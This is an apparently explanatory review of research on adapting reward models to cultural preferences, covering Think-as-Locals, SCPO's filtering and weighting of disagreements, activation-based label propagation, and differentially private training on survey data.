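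*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that rewards correlated with how predictable an answer was to particular language models, which is a measure of how closely it matches their style. A reward model trained on CARE could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as Japanese customs, because a few large models probably wrote many of CARE's preferred answers.

### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a training method called Think-as-Locals. The reward model reads a question and two answers, writes criteria for a good answer in that culture, and then judges the answers. For the chopsticks question, a useful criterion would be whether the answer mentions funeral customs.

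Training uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is +1 if the verdict matches the label in the training data and −1 if it doesn't. The second depends on whether the criteria made the correct verdict more likely:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\big[\log p_\theta(j \mid x, y_1, y_2, c) - \log p_\theta(j \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $c$ is the text of the criteria, $j$ is the correct verdict and $|j|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose the correct verdict is one token long and the model would give it a probability of 0.5 without any criteria. The reward is 0.47 if the criteria raise this probability to 0.8, and −0.51 if they lower it to 0.3.

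The second reward doesn't depend on whether the criteria are true. A false claim about Chinese funerals earns a reward if it favours the right answer, and nobody from the culture reads the criteria during training. When the researchers removed each reward in turn, accuracy fell most without the first. The second mainly made the criteria more consistent.

The training data combined CARE, HelpSteer3 and pairs the researchers prepared themselves. To separate the effect of these data from that of the method, they also retrained RM-R1, an existing reward model that generates reasoning before giving a verdict. The scores below cover only Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

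| Reward model | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without extra training | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B, as released | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B, retrained on the new data | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Think-as-Locals, 7B | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Think-as-Locals, 32B | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B without extra training | 76.0 | 92.3 |

Retraining RM-R1 on the new data raised its CARB score by 20.9 points, and Think-as-Locals scored 3.3 points higher still. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data, although the method seems to have helped too.

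Trained on suitable data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better on CARB than a general model more than 30 times its size. This is encouraging for projects with small budgets. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of CARE's native judgments from that of the researchers' own pairs. If those pairs resemble CARB's, the reward models may partly have learned what CARB's wrong answers look like.

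### Learning mainly from disagreements

People in Chile and Canada agree about much of what makes an answer good, and an ordinary reward model has usually learned these shared preferences already. SCPO, the method introduced in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), therefore concentrates training on the preferences that the ordinary model gets wrong. It trains a separate reward model for each country.

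It starts with a "global" reward model, one trained on general preference data. The global model scores both answers in each of a country's preference pairs, and a filter keeps the pair only if

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l)\big) < \tau$$

The left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the global model assigns to the local person's choice. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 keeps only the pairs in which the global model scores the rejected response higher. Raising it to 0.7 also keeps some pairs in which the model scores the person's choice slightly higher.

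Each remaining pair then gets a weight, which multiplies its loss during training:

$$W = \min\left(e^{\,[r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l)]/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows (it isn't the $\beta$ in DPO). Suppose the global model scores the locally preferred answer 1 point below the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the pair has a little over a third of its normal influence. The next table gives other cases, with $\tau$ at 0.7.

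| Score gap in the global model | Probability of the local choice | Kept? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 | No | – |
| +0.5 | 0.62 | Yes | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.37 |
| −3 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 |

Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM's ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, whose participants dominate PRISM. They used a small OpenAssistant reward model as both the global model and the starting point for training. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of people whose ratings it had not trained on, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

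| Training | All test pairs | Test pairs where the global model disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 0% |
| All of the country's data | 62.12% | 27.37% |
| Filtering alone | 46.87% | 63.01% |
| Weighting alone | 61.13% | 18.21% |
| Both, default settings | 62.72% | 40.57% |
| Both, adjusted settings | 63.42% | 28.69% |

The first row has a zero in the last column by definition, because that column contains only the global model's errors. Overall, filtering alone did worse than guessing. If a reward model trains only on cases where its current ranking is wrong, it learns to reverse that ranking even where it was right.

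The full method improves overall accuracy over ordinary tuning by 1.3 points with adjusted settings and 0.6 points with default ones. On the pairs that the global model got wrong, the adjusted version was hardly better than ordinary tuning. The default version did much better on those pairs, at 40.57%, with almost the same overall accuracy. Developers who want to capture what is distinctive about a country may therefore prefer the default version, despite its slightly lower overall score.

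The choice of pairs mattered. When Oh and colleagues replaced the filtered pairs with a random selection of the same size, accuracy fell from 63.73% to 60.26%.

The results were less favourable with a larger reward model, Tülu 3. Even after adjustment, the full method scored 61.79%, below the 62.86% from ordinary tuning. Weighting alone scored 63.01%.

SCPO also brought rewards closer to survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, raising the average similarity from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. But this average covers only four countries, chosen from those where SCPO had already beaten ordinary tuning, and similarity fell slightly in one of them, Australia.

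All the data, including those from Chile and Mexico, were in English, so the results may not apply to preferences people there would express in Spanish.

### Does SCPO discard real convictions?

SCPO gives the least weight to the judgments that contradict the global model most strongly. This is sensible if those judgments are mistakes, but if they are sincere, the method suppresses the views that most need a separate reward model.

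Oh and colleagues argue that very large disagreements are more likely than small ones to be errors. Some examples in PRISM support this. One answer about how many slices a cheesecake makes ends in stray computer code, and another is an abusive ramble about a family Christmas. Oh and colleagues also tried the opposite weighting, which emphasised strong disagreement, and accuracy fell to 56.62%.

Other examples are less clear. A Canadian asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and rated one answer 92 out of 100 and another 52. The global model scored the second answer 1.4 points higher, so the pair's weight was about 0.25. A 40-point gap in the participant's ratings doesn't look like a mistake, but the formula doesn't use those ratings.

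The problem could be worse for cultural knowledge than for opinions. Suppose a global model misses the link between upright chopsticks and funerals, and scores the answer that they insult the cook 3 points higher than the correct one. The method would treat a Chinese annotator's correction as probable noise and give it only 5% of the normal influence, even though it is one of the most useful judgments in the dataset.

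Overall accuracy can't settle the matter, because an average over all test pairs mostly reflects widely shared preferences. Repeated judgments of the same prompt would be more informative. If one Chilean strongly disagrees with the global model, it may be an error, but if nine out of ten do, it almost certainly isn't. Community Alignment has repeated judgments for its shared prompts, so researchers could give less weight to isolated disagreements there while keeping the full weight of common ones.

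### From 500 labels to 50,000

Reward models still need a fair number of human judgments. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* starts with 500 or fewer and labels many more pairs using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

The method has four steps:

1. People mark the better answer in up to 500 pairs.
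2. The language model reads each answer, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, usually from layers just past the middle of the network.
3. They train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish preferred from rejected answers.
4. The probe scores both answers in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Preference tuning then uses these labels.

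Training the probe takes under a minute on one graphics processor. Its accuracy depends mainly on the dataset. It was right in 75% to 80% of pairs from Nectar, a synthetic dataset, and in about 58% to 62% of pairs from HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

| Languages | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian and Japanese | Finding the preferred answer | 65–69% |
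| Most of the African languages tested | Detecting positive or negative sentiment | Over 70% |
| Mozambican Portuguese | Detecting positive or negative sentiment | Up to 84% |
| Amharic | Detecting positive or negative sentiment | 58–60% |

The African results look promising, but recognising whether a post is cheerful is a different task from judging which answer suits a culture. The preference results cover only languages with plenty of text online.

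At 67% accuracy, about 16,500 of 50,000 labels would be wrong, but the larger number of pairs can make up for these errors. On HH-RLHF, models tuned with DPO on the probe's labels beat models tuned directly on the original 500 pairs in four of five cases. With the largest model, Qwen3-14B, the version tuned on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. Direct tuning caught up at between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

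CARE's Arabic and Japanese training sets are below that range, and its Chinese set is within it. If the break-even point is similar for cultural questions, label propagation might therefore help most with the Arabic and Japanese sets.

The choice of tuning method also matters, because DPO performs poorly when labels are wrong. In a small human evaluation, a Llama model tuned with DPO on the probe's labels lost 65.1% of comparisons with one tuned on 50,000 original labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting, the model tuned on the probe's labels won 76.2%.

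### What alignment does to the signal

In standard preference datasets, the activations for preferred and rejected answers form overlapping clusters with different centres. After SFT and preference tuning, the distance between the centres grew by up to 40%. With PRISM, by contrast, the centres were distinct in a pretrained Llama model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the aligned version.

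One explanation is that alignment strengthens the distinctions its training data reward and weakens others, much as pooling preferences can suppress a minority's answer. If so, developers who want to adapt a model to an unusual group should train the probe on a version from before preference tuning. However, the experiment compared preferred answers with rejected ones, not one group with another, so it doesn't directly show that alignment removes differences between groups.

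The researchers also tried to adapt models to PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 of this group's labels and used it to relabel about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset. In six of eight cases, a model tuned on these pairs gave answers closer to ones the group had preferred than did a model trained on all the group's own labels.

The study measured closeness with a text similarity score, which may capture little more than style. It also didn't compare the probe with one trained on 500 labels from another group, so the gain could come from general preferences that young Africans share with everyone else. And "Africa" combines countries whose customs differ at least as much as those of Arab League countries.

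Propagation also copies any bias in the original labels into the new ones. If all 500 come from students in the capital, the other 50,000 will also reflect those students' views, and the larger dataset will look more representative than it is.

### Protecting the people who answer

People may be reluctant to give their views on religion or politics if someone could later extract them from a model. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, tested protections for training data based on the World Values Survey. The simplest one randomly replaces some labels before training. For a question with four options, the chance of keeping the true label is

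$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon} + 3}$$

A smaller privacy budget $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection. On GlobalOpinionQA, a model trained without protection had a similarity of 0.843 to people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity fell to 0.836 with $\epsilon$ at 5 and to 0.748 with $\epsilon$ at 1, still above the untrained model's 0.686. On the World Values Survey data, replacing labels also worked better than adding noise to the training updates, a common alternative.

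A small community would lose many of its labels under the strong setting. With $\epsilon$ at 5, about 98% of four-option labels stay the same. With $\epsilon$ at 1, only 48% do, so a project with 500 labels would keep about 240 intact.
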